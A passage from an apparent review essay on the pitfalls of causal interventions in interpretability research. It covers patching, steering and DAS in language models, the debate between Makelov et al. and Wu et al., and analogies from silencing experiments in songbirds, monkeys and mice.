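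The researchers' explanation is that the two positions hold copies of the same evaluation and the model can use either. This fits the patching result and would explain why the newline seems dispensable unless the answer token is also ablated. But two ablations may simply do more damage than one. Ablating the answer token together with the readable but inert neighbour would test this, since on the researchers' account ablating the neighbour should add no further damage. The newline is sufficient to restore most of the behaviour, but the evidence that the model ordinarily relies on it is indirect. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same combination of results.

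Error detection also matters for what the model does next. On a second attempt, Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged as wrong, but only 27% of the wrong answers it had endorsed. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Probes on the newline could predict, slightly better than chance (an AUROC of 0.61), which changed answers would be right, but none of the model's outward signs of confidence could.

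However, Kumaran and colleagues showed only that restoring the newline changes Gemma's yes-or-no verdict. They did not test whether patching it also changes Gemma's second answer. The prompt for the second attempt included the verdict, so some of the link between detecting an error and correcting it may come from the model reading its own verdict.

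## The objection that a successful intervention may use an abnormal route

Zebra finches sing a learned courtship song that varies little between performances. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into Nif, a small region of the finch's brain. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their song had broken down into the variable, unstructured sounds of a young bird starting to learn. The researchers also destroyed Nif permanently in five birds, and these birds sang much as before once they resumed singing, two days after surgery. The breakdown under muscimol therefore isn't enough to show that Nif helps produce the song.

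Sceptics raise the same difficulty about confidence in language models. An intervention can reliably change behaviour without acting through the mechanism that normally produces that behaviour.

### Silencing one region can disable another

The birds with lesions did not sing between the surgery and the second day, so they had no chance to relearn the song by practising. Leakage of the drug doesn't explain the contrast either, because the same dose left the song intact when injected 300 to 500 micrometres above Nif, closer to the next song region.

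That next region, HVC, is thought to generate the song's timing, and it receives excitation from Nif. Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of it, spontaneous activity in HVC collapsed, then recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs after the lesion were badly degraded. By the second day, the song had reliably returned to its old form, and so had most of HVC's firing pattern during song. HVC's activity initially changed more in birds that had lost more of Nif.

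The researchers simulated HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons activates the next. Without Nif's excitation, many neurons did not reach their firing threshold, so the chain slowed or stopped early. When the simulated neurons could adjust their own excitability to restore their usual level of activity, the chain ran properly again. Silencing Nif appears to have disrupted the song by pushing HVC out of its normal operating range.

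Rats showed a similar contrast. Rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, can still do so when tested 5 to 10 days after losing their motor cortex to a lesion. But silencing the motor cortex with muscimol disrupted trained rats' timing, and so did stimulating it with light at a level too weak to move a resting rat. Stimulating a brain area, like silencing it, can therefore make the area seem necessary for a behavior that the animal can perform without it.

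### Instructive and permissive roles

*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025) credits the songbird study with a distinction between instructive and permissive regions, which fits these results. A region is instructive if it supplies information that the behaviour uses. It is permissive if the behaviour needs it only to keep other circuits working, for example by providing steady excitation.

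Suppose a downstream circuit produces the behaviour *y* from two inputs: *a* from the region under study, and *u* from everywhere else.

$$y=f(u,a)$$

If the region is permissive, *f* gives the same result for every normal value of *a* and fails only when *a* leaves its normal range, whereas if the region is instructive, two normal values of *a* can lead to different behaviour. Silencing replaces *f*(*u*, *a*) with *f*(*u*, 0), which changes the behaviour in either case. To tell the roles apart, an experimenter has to replace one normal value of *a* with another and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

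A later songbird experiment partly does this. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025) reports that 200-millisecond pulses of light on Nif's nerve endings in HVC during song left the song's accuracy unchanged in four birds. If Nif controlled the song from moment to moment, even a short disturbance should have affected it. The result fits a permissive role, but a null result in four birds is modest evidence.

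Recovery after a lesion doesn't prove that a region was permissive, because another region may have taken over its function. Quintana and colleagues concluded from a three-stage silencing experiment that mouse visual cortex is instructive for a task the mice could also learn to do without it. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports the view of Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, that any one manipulation may show only part of what is happening.

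A direction in a transformer could also be permissive. Suppose its value is large and nearly constant, and later layers depend on it because it affects how layer normalisation rescales everything else. Deleting it would disrupt the model's confidence ratings, along with much else, even though it carries no information about any particular answer. Mean ablation is a more informative test because it replaces the value with its average over many questions, which keeps the constant and removes only the variation. Kumaran and colleagues used mean ablation at the newline after the answer in their study of stated confidence. They also replaced one question's naturally occurring state with another's, and the ratings moved towards the confidence of the question that supplied the new state. A purely permissive state should not have that effect, so the songbird objection has little force against the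 swaps. A different objection applies to interventions that write new values into a network.

### How a patch can switch on an idle unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number *x*, computes three hidden units, and adds them up with fixed weights:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x$$

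The network copies its input, *x*, to its output through the third unit. The first unit also contains *x*, but its output weight is zero, so it is causally disconnected. The second unit could affect the output strongly but is zero for every input, and Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

Now patch one direction. Given a unit-length vector *v*, the experimenter changes only the part of *h* that lies along *v*, setting it to the value from another run *h′*:

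$$\tilde h = h+(v^\top h'-v^\top h)\,v$$

If the original input is 1 and the second input is 5, then *h* = (1, 0, 1) and *h′* = (5, 0, 5).

| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the first or second unit alone does nothing. Patching their even mixture, *v* = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), changes the output from 1 to 5, the same output that the second input produces. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along *v*, and this difference comes from the first unit, which the output ignores. Adding that much of *v* raises both units by 2. The network never uses the second unit, but its output weight doubles the added 2, so the output rises by 4. An experimenter who saw only the outputs would conclude that the mixture carries the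 signal.

An intervention on the hidden layer of a transformer's MLP has many ways to take an abnormal route. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer's activity have no effect on anything later. Some of these dimensions will still distinguish the prompts being compared, and a search for effective directions can combine them with others that do affect the output.

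Makelov and colleagues propose two checks, both of which split *v* into a part that the output weights cancel and a part that they transmit. The first check is to patch only the transmitted part. If the effect disappears, the original result depended on activity that the model cannot use. The second is to compare how much ordinary examples vary along each part. If they vary mostly along the cancelled part, the transmitted part is dormant or nearly dormant.

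### The dispute over GPT-2

They applied these checks to a task in which GPT-2 completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went shopping, John handed some milk to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record which name came first, and that later heads use this to pick the name that isn't repeated. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched its hidden layer with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching it produces the desired output. They then repeated the search in the residual stream after layer 8.

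The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds, each patch removed. A figure above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its readable part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual-stream direction holds up well under testing, but the MLP direction loses most of its effect when only its readable part remains. Patching the entire MLP state slightly *strengthens* the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one is not evidence that the MLP had learned anything about names.

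In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended DAS, which several of them had developed. They point out that the MLP patch changed GPT-2's choice of name only 4.2% of the time, which they would call a failure to find anything. A log-odds measure can show a large effect even when the model's answer doesn't change. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for that name roughly halves, but it still gives the same answer. They also object to a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, because a direction trained that way may only produce one memorised answer.

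Makelov and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They tested the name directions on sentences with new names and wording. They also argue that several components often perform the same task, so if three of them each shifted the log-odds by half, the answer would robustly change. The two sides came closer to agreeing about overfitting. The conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024), which Geiger also co-wrote, reports that the effect is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

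The reply also includes a counterexample from the three-unit network, but it uses a vector of the wrong length. Wu and colleagues apply the first check to the third unit, which everyone would agree carries the signal. The readable part of that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so a faithful direction would fail the check. However, the patching formula assumes a vector of unit length, and this one is shorter. Rescaling it gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes, although a footnote in the reply suggests that rescaling would make the mismatch worse.

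Rescaling doesn't fix the check, though, because the misleading mixture now passes too, with the same output of 5. Without rescaling, the mixture gives 2.6, so it loses less of its effect than the faithful direction does. The check cannot work in a network this small, because the network has a single output and only one direction in its hidden layer can influence it. The part of every patch that affects the output therefore points the same way. GPT-2's MLP writes to 768 dimensions, so the check may be able to separate directions there, and the results in the table are stronger evidence for either side than the toy example is.

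Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a mechanism. One can describe the three-unit network as copying its input three times and adding the copies as *x* − *x* + *x*. On this description, the mixture of the first two units is a working path that another path always cancels, and patching it merely breaks the cancellation. Wu and colleagues regard such findings as facts about the network's geometry and reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues accept that the toy example allows both descriptions. But they doubt that the cancellation description fits real models, because it would require strong signals that cancel almost perfectly in nearly every MLP that sits between two communicating components.

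The difference has little practical importance for a claim about confidence. If a path's effects always cancel on ordinary inputs, variation along it never affects what the model does, so the path isn't how the model uses its confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues' experiment is less exposed to this problem than a DAS experiment would be. They intervened in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer false results because every update at a token position has to pass through it. Their steering vectors were differences between average states on high- and low-confidence questions. Activation along a dormant direction, by definition, hardly differs between such groups, so the vectors should contain little of that direction. But averages over a few dozen questions are noisy, and adding a vector at a large strength can push a state beyond the range the model normally reaches.

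### Leaving the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions routinely produce states outside the natural range. Suppose a model's natural states for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius *r*. Combining the horizontal coordinate of one natural state at the edge with the vertical coordinate of another can produce a state *r*√2 from the centre, which is outside the disc. The same happens for nearly every shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

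They also measured the problem in language models, altering states with three common methods: patching along a difference of averages, DAS, and rebuilding a state from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent states as sums of a few recurring patterns. With every method, the altered states differed from natural ones more than two samples of natural states differed from each other.

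Some of this is harmless. If the next step in the computation multiplies the state by a matrix *W*, a change *δ* with

$$W(h+\delta)=Wh$$

cannot affect anything that follows. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it brings in a hidden pathway that produces the expected behaviour by other means, or if it causes a dormant change, one that doesn't show in the behaviour under test but would show elsewhere. A vector that makes a model abstain less might, for instance, also make it less careful about following instructions, and an experiment that counts only abstentions would never reveal it.

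Whether a departure from natural states does harm depends on the claim. An engineer who just wants a model to abstain more often may not care how a steering vector works, but it matters to a researcher who claims that the model uses the vector's direction as its confidence. A rule against all unnatural states would throw out sound results along with bad ones. In the three-unit network, for example, the good patch identifies the right unit even though no input produces (1, 0, 5). Grant and colleagues offer a training penalty that keeps altered states closer to natural ones, but it reduces departures in general without singling out the harmful ones.

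### Planted pathways

Researchers can't check whether a successful intervention in an ordinary model took an abnormal route, because they don't fully know the normal one. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by building the abnormal routes. They added hidden pathways to four openly available models (GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B) and ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. The models had to choose between "is" and "are", or between "he" and "she".

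Each planted unit responds to one direction in the activity of a later layer, and only above a threshold set slightly higher than any test prompt reaches, so on those prompts the units stay inactive and the model's choices don't change. Half of the units respond to directions in which natural states already vary a good deal, so an exaggerated natural change can trigger them. The rest respond to directions with very little natural variation, like the second unit in the toy network. After each intervention, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off and checked the model's answer again. If the intervention had produced the intended answer and switching off the pathways flipped it, the intervention had succeeded by an abnormal route.

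The distance between an altered state and the nearest natural states did not work as a warning sign of an abnormal route. For the choice between "he" and "she", wrong-route successes were usually *closer* to natural states than genuine successes were, likely because a planted pathway can change the decision after a small push, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. The three-unit network shows the same pattern. Its natural states lie on the line (*x*, 0, *x*), and the misleading patch ends about 2.4 units from that line, compared with about 2.8 for the faithful patch.

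Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the altered state. For every MLP neuron in the later layers, they recorded the range of activity in natural runs that gave the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeated the intervention while holding each neuron within its range. If *D* is the model's preference for its answer, measured as a difference in log-odds, and *D*_clamped is the preference that remains, the score is

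$$\mathrm{HPC}=\frac{\max\bigl(0,\ \operatorname{sign}(D)\,(D-D_{\text{clamped}})\bigr)}{\text{median natural } |D|}$$

HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution. A score of 1 means that the preference produced by unnatural activity is as large as the model's typical preference on an ordinary prompt. Harmless departures from natural activity score zero because they leave later neurons unchanged.

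The next table gives the AUROC of three measures for distinguishing wrong-route successes from genuine ones, where 0.5 is chance. Each range covers both tasks and all four models. The last column shows a variant that first moves each later layer's activity onto the pattern formed by its 30 nearest natural neighbours.

| Where the planted pathway sends its output | Distance from natural states | Range clamping | Projection, then clamping |
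|---|---|---|---|
| New units, normally silent | 0.21–0.60 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| One existing neuron | 0.26–0.59 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| 128 neurons, each kept within its natural range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores in the first three rows are less impressive than they look because clamping a normally silent unit to its natural range switches it off, which is nearly how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-route success. They treat these rows as a sanity check. In the last row, every neuron has an ordinary value and only the combination is unnatural, so range clamping has little to correct. It scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. The projection helped in both Pythia models and on one of Qwen's two tasks, but scored 0.48 on the other. Clamping can also trigger self-repair in later layers,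 which distorts the measured loss.

### Training a direction can inflate its effect

Methods that search for a powerful direction are especially likely to find abnormal routes. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with pathways from the first three rows, between 81% and 100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task depended mostly on the planted route. The share was smaller on the "is" or "are" task, where the natural signal is stronger, and in GPT-2 it was almost zero on that task. A penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut GPT-2's share on the "he" or "she" task from nearly 100% to under 5%.

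A trained direction can also exaggerate a mechanism without any planted pathway. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) starts from published results in which patching one learned direction often changes the output more than patching the whole state that contains it. On one standard benchmark, the score for DAS is typically two to three times that of whole-state patching. Effect size therefore can't measure how much of a concept a direction carries, because a direction can't carry more of the concept than the state that contains it.

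For a small change, the explanation is simple algebra. Let Δ be the difference between the two states and *w* the sensitivity of the output to each dimension of the state. Patching everything changes the output by *w*·Δ, while patching one unit-length direction *d* changes it by

$$e(d)=(w\cdot d)\,(d\cdot\Delta)$$

The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to *w*·Δ, but some can be negative. One direction exceeds the whole exactly when the remaining ones pull the output back. The largest possible effect for a given pair of states is

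$$\max_d e(d)=\tfrac12\bigl(w\cdot\Delta+\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\bigr)$$

In the three-unit network, with *w* = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (4, 0, 4), patching the whole state raises the output by 4. Patching only along the best single direction raises it by about 8.3, to 9.3, although neither input produces an output above 5 without patching. If training always rewards a larger effect, the learned direction will move towards this one.

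Tanyel and Ayvaz confirmed that the training objective was largely responsible for DAS's inflated effects. In fourteen models, DAS trained in the usual way on the final state before the output had a far larger effect than replacing the entire input. When they instead trained it to match the effect of that replacement, most of the excess disappeared. Inside the network, DAS trained with the usual objective found effective directions even where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

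These findings imply that if future work trains a confidence direction that controls stated confidence more strongly than the whole state does, that direction would not be a purer confidence signal. This criticism mostly does not apply to Kumaran and colleagues' existing experiments, because their patches and swaps copied whole states, and they computed their steering vectors from averages without training them for effect. They did introduce some selection by reporting the layer where steering worked best.

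### What unmodified models show

The strongest reply to the sceptics comes from the same study by Liu and Chen. Planted pathways show what can go wrong but not how often it does, so they also ran their interventions on the original models. With whole-state patching, differences of averages and DAS, out-of-range activity in later neurons contributed more than the size of a typical preference in at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task, and in none in Qwen2.5-7B.

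Liu and Chen then made the test harder by forbidding DAS to use its best direction and the main direction of natural variation. In the larger Pythia model, DAS still succeeded on about a quarter to a third of examples. None of those 2,232 successes depended on out-of-range neurons to that degree. Most likely, the model spreads the genuine signal over more directions than they had excluded. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that hidden routes are less common than the toy example suggests. But it doesn't contradict Makelov and colleagues, because Liu and Chen intervened in the residual stream, where both sides expect DAS to work.

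Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. Under the same restriction, 49 of 154 successes on "is" or "are" depended heavily on out-of-range activity, as did 10 of 71 on "he" or "she". All of these came from interventions at the last token and involved normally active neurons pushed beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these only candidates because, without a planted pathway, they cannot confirm that the model took a route it never normally uses. Self-repair may also have inflated the scores.

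The near-zero figures rule out only the abnormal routes that the test can detect. With planted pathways present, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-route successes when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of their values was unnatural. The results are therefore good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks don't work by driving single neurons to extremes, but they barely test whether the interventions work through unnatural combinations. The tasks are also simple choices between two words, and no one has yet run this test on a model's confidence.

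### The natural-range check on stated confidence

Kumaran and colleagues checked whether their edits pushed the model into unnatural states. For all four types of edit to the residual stream (steering, patching, mean ablation and swaps), they compared how far the edit moved a state with how far apart natural states are on different trials. The shifts stayed within that natural variability. Together with the null results at the inert token after the newline, this makes it unlikely that the ratings changed only because large edits disrupted the model's processing.

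Requiring an edit to be shorter than the distance between two natural states does much less against a hidden pathway. Different questions and answers produce quite different states, so an edit can meet this requirement and still point in a direction no natural state takes. The misleading patch in the three-unit network would pass easily, since it moves the state by about 2.8 and the two natural states are about 5.7 apart. Liu and Chen's results also showed that distance at the site of the intervention was a poor guide to the route by which it worked. The inert token is a limited control here, because a hidden pathway could start from the newline but not from its neighbour.

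The check is more convincing for some edits than for others. Kumaran and colleagues steered at strengths of 2 and 5, which adds a multiple of a natural difference. In Liu and Chen's experiments, this kind of exaggeration activated planted pathways, even with directions trained on the unmodified model. A swap inserts a state that the model did produce, but puts it in an unnatural context, because the newline now reflects one question while the tokens before it belong to another. Any sign of abnormal processing would appear in later layers, at the tokens that combine information from both questions, so a distance measured at the newline cannot detect it.

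## The objection that a failed inactivation proves little

Neuroscientists have argued for years over a case in which silencing a signal had little effect on behaviour, which would naturally suggest that the behaviour never depended on that signal. The lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of parietal cortex towards the back of the brain, contains neurons whose activity climbs while a monkey watches moving dots, and climbs faster when the motion is stronger. One would expect this of neurons that add up the evidence for a decision. Yet when one team silenced LIP, the monkeys' decisions hardly changed.

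### Silencing an area that tracks the decision

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from LIP and from the motion area MT while two monkeys judged which way a display was drifting. They measured how closely each neuron followed the decision by its choice probability, which is the chance that, for exactly the same display, the neuron fired more on a trial when the monkey chose one answer than on a trial when it chose the other. It is calculated like an AUROC, so 0.5 means no relation. MT neurons averaged 0.54 and LIP neurons 0.70. Timing may explain part of the gap, because the researchers counted LIP's spikes just before the eye movement that reported the choice, and MT's while the display was still on.

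They then silenced each area with muscimol and fitted the monkeys' choices with an S-shaped curve:

$$P(\text{chooses the target on a given side})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(x-\alpha)}}$$

Here *x* is the strength of the motion towards that side, *β* is the monkey's sensitivity to motion, and *α* is its bias for or against that side.

Muscimol in MT cut sensitivity by 68.5%. Sensitivity returned to normal when the researchers moved the display to a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons did not cover. In 21 sessions with muscimol in LIP, sensitivity fell by only 3.7%, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.16), and bias barely changed (*p* = 0.93). The monkeys apparently did not need LIP for the task, even though its activity was more closely tied to their choices than MT's was.

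The drug did reach LIP. Electrodes a millimetre from the injection fell silent, and Katz and colleagues estimate that it silenced the cortex for about 2.5 millimetres in every direction. It also affected another behaviour. When the monkeys could earn a reward by looking towards either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the side opposite the drug about 9% less often. (Each hemisphere deals mainly with the opposite side of space.)

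Even so, the statistics reported for the null result imply that the true change in sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 2%. This range rules out a loss as large as the one in MT, but not a small contribution from LIP.

Katz and colleagues also checked whether other tissue was compensating. They tracked performance within and across sessions, and in 13 sessions they also measured it while the drug was being infused. In six more sessions, they put both targets on the side served by the silenced LIP, so that the other hemisphere could help less. They found no sign of compensation in any of these checks, but acknowledged that other areas might do the same work in parallel and that faster methods would give a better test.

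### A bias that fades while the tissue stays silent

*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, 2022) describes a repeat of the test with four monkeys. The researchers first mapped LIP for neurons that keep firing while a monkey remembers where to look, since earlier work had linked those neurons to decisions. The neurons were spread over a strip 6 to 10 millimetres long and 3 to 7 millimetres wide. To cover more of them, the researchers silenced about 1.5 times the volume that Katz and colleagues had. Two of the monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. Three monkeys received muscimol. The fourth had an engineered receptor in its LIP neurons that let another drug, clozapine, quieten them.

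In the first 100 trials after inactivation, all four monkeys chose the target opposite the silenced LIP less often, at nearly every level of difficulty. The change was mainly in bias, and the effects on sensitivity were inconsistent. In sessions with a clear early bias, the monkeys at first got about 60% of trials right when the correct target was on the affected side and 80–100% when it was on the other side. This gap shrank over the next few hundred trials and had almost disappeared by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias also weakened from one session to the next.

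Electrodes showed that the tissue stayed silent throughout, so the neurons had not recovered. At the end of the sessions, the researchers also offered two of the monkeys a choice between two equal pieces of fruit, one on each side of the mouth. Both monkeys still strongly preferred the piece on the unaffected side, even though they had recovered on the trained task. Feedback may have driven that recovery, because a biased monkey keeps losing juice on the trained task, while the fruit test has no wrong answer. Jeurissen and colleagues did not identify the mechanism or the tissue that took over. That tissue could have been the unsilenced parts of LIP, the LIP in the other hemisphere, or frontal areas with similar neurons.

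The evidence for recovery within a session is very strong in three monkeys and borderline in the fourth (*p* = 0.06). However, the researchers analysed only sessions that began with a significant bias. This selection tends to exaggerate the early bias, so some of the decline would have appeared by chance. The decline across sessions doesn't have this problem, but in one monkey it is partly confounded with dose, because that monkey received 45 microlitres of muscimol in its first session and usually 20 after that. The monkey given clozapine showed no decline across sessions, but the researchers varied its dose, which could have hidden one.

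### How far the two results fit together

The simplest way to reconcile the results is that Katz and colleagues missed a temporary effect. They fitted one curve to each whole session, typically about 400 trials, and left out the first 10 to 30 as a warm-up. A bias that fades over a few hundred trials would look small when averaged over the session. If they also silenced fewer of the relevant neurons, the bias would have started smaller, and the surrounding neurons might have taken over sooner.

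One of Jeurissen and colleagues' sessions seems to support this. They injected only 8 microlitres, close to the earlier study's average of 7.4, and saw no effect on behaviour. But this was the monkey's fourth session, when its bias was already fading, so either the small dose or earlier compensation could explain the missing effect.

Katz and colleagues can reasonably reply that they looked for an early effect and found none. They tracked bias in a moving window of 40 trials and saw no dip at the start. That plot averages over all 21 sessions, so it could hide an effect confined to the first few, but they also analyzed the sessions in order and found no trend in bias. Their observations of the monkeys during the infusion are less convincing, because the drug silences neurons gradually and the monkeys might have compensated as it took effect.

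The tasks differed too. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that the moving elements in the earlier display were so conspicuous that monkeys had little need to add up evidence over time. If so, there would be little reason to expect LIP to matter. Katz and colleagues also tested the standard moving dots and found no disruption, though they ran only two such sessions.

The deeper disagreement is about what the bias means. A monkey that neglects one side of space will choose the target there less often, whether or not LIP helps weigh evidence. Katz and colleagues found such a bias in their free-choice test. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that the LIP in the other hemisphere represents the evidence for both answers, so losing one LIP should produce mainly a bias. Both accounts predict a bias, so finding one doesn't show which is right.

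A failed inactivation is more informative when it tests a specific prediction. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) reports that silencing the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that controls eye movements, slowed monkeys' decisions most when the motion was weakest. This should happen if the monkeys needed more evidence before committing to an answer. For the weakest motion, the delay was about five times what slower eye movements could account for. Silencing LIP has not produced that pattern. LIP may still contribute in other ways, such as evaluating the display itself. Katz and colleagues silenced the part of LIP that represents a target, not the part that represents the motion. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* (2025) describes inactivation experiments by Freedman and colleagues in which LIP helped monkeys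 evaluate task-relevant stimuli.

Together, the experiments suggest that LIP normally contributes to these decisions but that monkeys can soon manage without it. They don't show that LIP adds up the evidence.

### Compensation within a single trial

Compensation can be much faster than this. In the laser experiment on MT that measured confidence through the sure bet, Fetsch and colleagues found that the effects depended on when in a session a trial came and how long the dots stayed on the screen. The table gives the shifts in percentage points of motion strength. Positive numbers are in the direction expected from silencing the neurons.

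| Trials | Shift in choices | Shift in sure bets |
|---|---|---|
| First 500 in a session | 3.5 (*p* = 0.001) | 3.8 (*p* = 0.05) |
| After the first 500 | 0.7 (*p* = 0.26) | −0.1 (*p* = 0.93) |
| Dots shown for less than about 350 ms | 4.7 (*p* = 0.0006) | 5.7 (*p* = 0.004) |
| Dots shown for longer | 0.6 (*p* = 0.50) | −0.4 (*p* = 0.84) |

The top two rows come from the ten longest sessions, and the bottom two from the first 500 trials of every session.

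In the ten long sessions, the laser reduced activity by 28% on early trials and by 40% on later ones. The suppression grew stronger as the effect on behaviour disappeared, so recovery of the neurons doesn't explain the fading.

Reward learning doesn't explain it well either. The laser was on for a random half of trials, and the shifts are differences between trials with and without it. If a monkey had learned to favor the other direction, its choices would have changed on both kinds of trial and the difference would have remained. To remove the difference, it would have had to correct its choices on laser trials alone, and it had no incentive to do so. The monkeys earned about 4% more reward with the laser on, because the bias was small and their sensitivity to motion rose slightly.

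The effect of duration is even harder to explain. Short and long displays came in random order, so the monkeys couldn't tell in advance how long the dots would last and can't have treated the early evidence differently on long trials from the start. The laser suppressed the early activity equally on short and long trials, so something must have corrected for the suppression as the display continued. Fetsch and colleagues offer an explanation that they call speculative. They suggest that the areas that receive MT's output detect that the suppressed activity is abnormal and turn to other sources of evidence. This would take a few hundred milliseconds at first, but later in the session it would happen from the beginning of a trial.

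There are also statistical reasons for caution. The researchers noticed the fading while they were collecting data and devised the tests afterwards. They restricted these analyses to trials on which activity fell by more than 25%, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. For confidence, they also moved the boundary between early and late trials from trial 578 to trial 300, because the effect had faded sooner and seemed to reverse for a while. Direct comparisons of early and late trials gave *p* = 0.01 for choice and 0.02 for confidence. The tests of duration gave *p* = 0.04 for choice and 0.002 for confidence, and only the last of these four results would meet a much stricter standard. Together, the results are stronger evidence than any one of them alone, because the effects on choice and confidence faded in similar ways.

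When Fetsch and colleagues applied the same analysis to one monkey's data from the earlier stimulation experiment, they found that the electrical current biased choices and sure bets as much at the end of a session as at the start. Silenced neurons may be easier for the brain to ignore than neurons that send a false signal, although the difference might also come from using light in one experiment and current in the other. Either way, stimulating a site could change behaviour even if silencing it does not, and the two results wouldn't contradict each other.

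Training can also make an area dispensable over a much longer period. In *Emergence of cortical network motifs for short-term memory during learning* (2023), silencing the parietal cortex impaired expert mice on a memory task (*p* = 0.005), but after another 18 to 50 training sessions it had no significant effect (*p* = 0.34). With only four or five mice in each group, the evidence is suggestive at best. The possibility still matters because animals in neuroscience experiments often train for months or years before researchers silence an area.

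### Silencing one side, then both

The monkey experiments don't show which tissue compensates. To find out, an experimenter has to silence the suspected backup as well. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend this strategy to researchers who study neural networks, citing a 2016 mouse experiment by Li and colleagues. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neural activity in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres indicates which movement it will make. Briefly silencing one side during the wait disrupted the activity there, but it soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When Li and colleagues silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. An experimenter who had tested only one side at a time might have concluded that neither was needed.

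*Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2021) followed this up by recording from both hemispheres at once. Mice felt an object with their whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds, and then licked left or right to report where it had been. Silencing one side reduced accuracy only from 83.9% to 77.3% (chance is 50%), but this average covers large differences between mice. In many mice, each side kept its information about the coming lick while the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left side also removed the information on the right, although silencing the right had little effect on the left.

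Mice recovered best when the hemisphere that had not been inactivated kept its information. Two copies were therefore not enough, because damage to one could spread to the other. The imbalance between the hemispheres also depended on the task. The object normally touched the right whiskers, which send their signals to the left hemisphere. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the object on the left, the right hemisphere became dominant.

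The logic of joint silencing can be put as a simple sum. Let *d*_A and *d*_B be the losses in performance from silencing two areas separately, and *d*_AB the loss from silencing both. Then

$$I=d_{AB}-(d_A+d_B)$$

is near zero if the areas make separate contributions, and clearly positive if each can cover for the other. It can also be positive because behaviour tolerates a little damage and then collapses, so experimenters need a control in which they silence one of the areas together with an unrelated one. When researchers ablated the newline and the answer token in Gemma, the losses in error detection fit this pattern, but the experiment lacked such a control.

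### Making a null result informative

In the monkey with the engineered receptor, the bias grew steeply with the dose of clozapine (*p* = 10⁻⁸), so an experiment that used only the lowest doses could easily have missed it. Katz and colleagues found no relation between dose and behaviour, and concluded that all their doses were probably large enough to have the maximum effect. But dose would also make no difference if every dose had left too many of the relevant neurons working. To tell which explanation is right, researchers need a dose known to change the behaviour in question, or recordings that show how much of the relevant population has gone silent.

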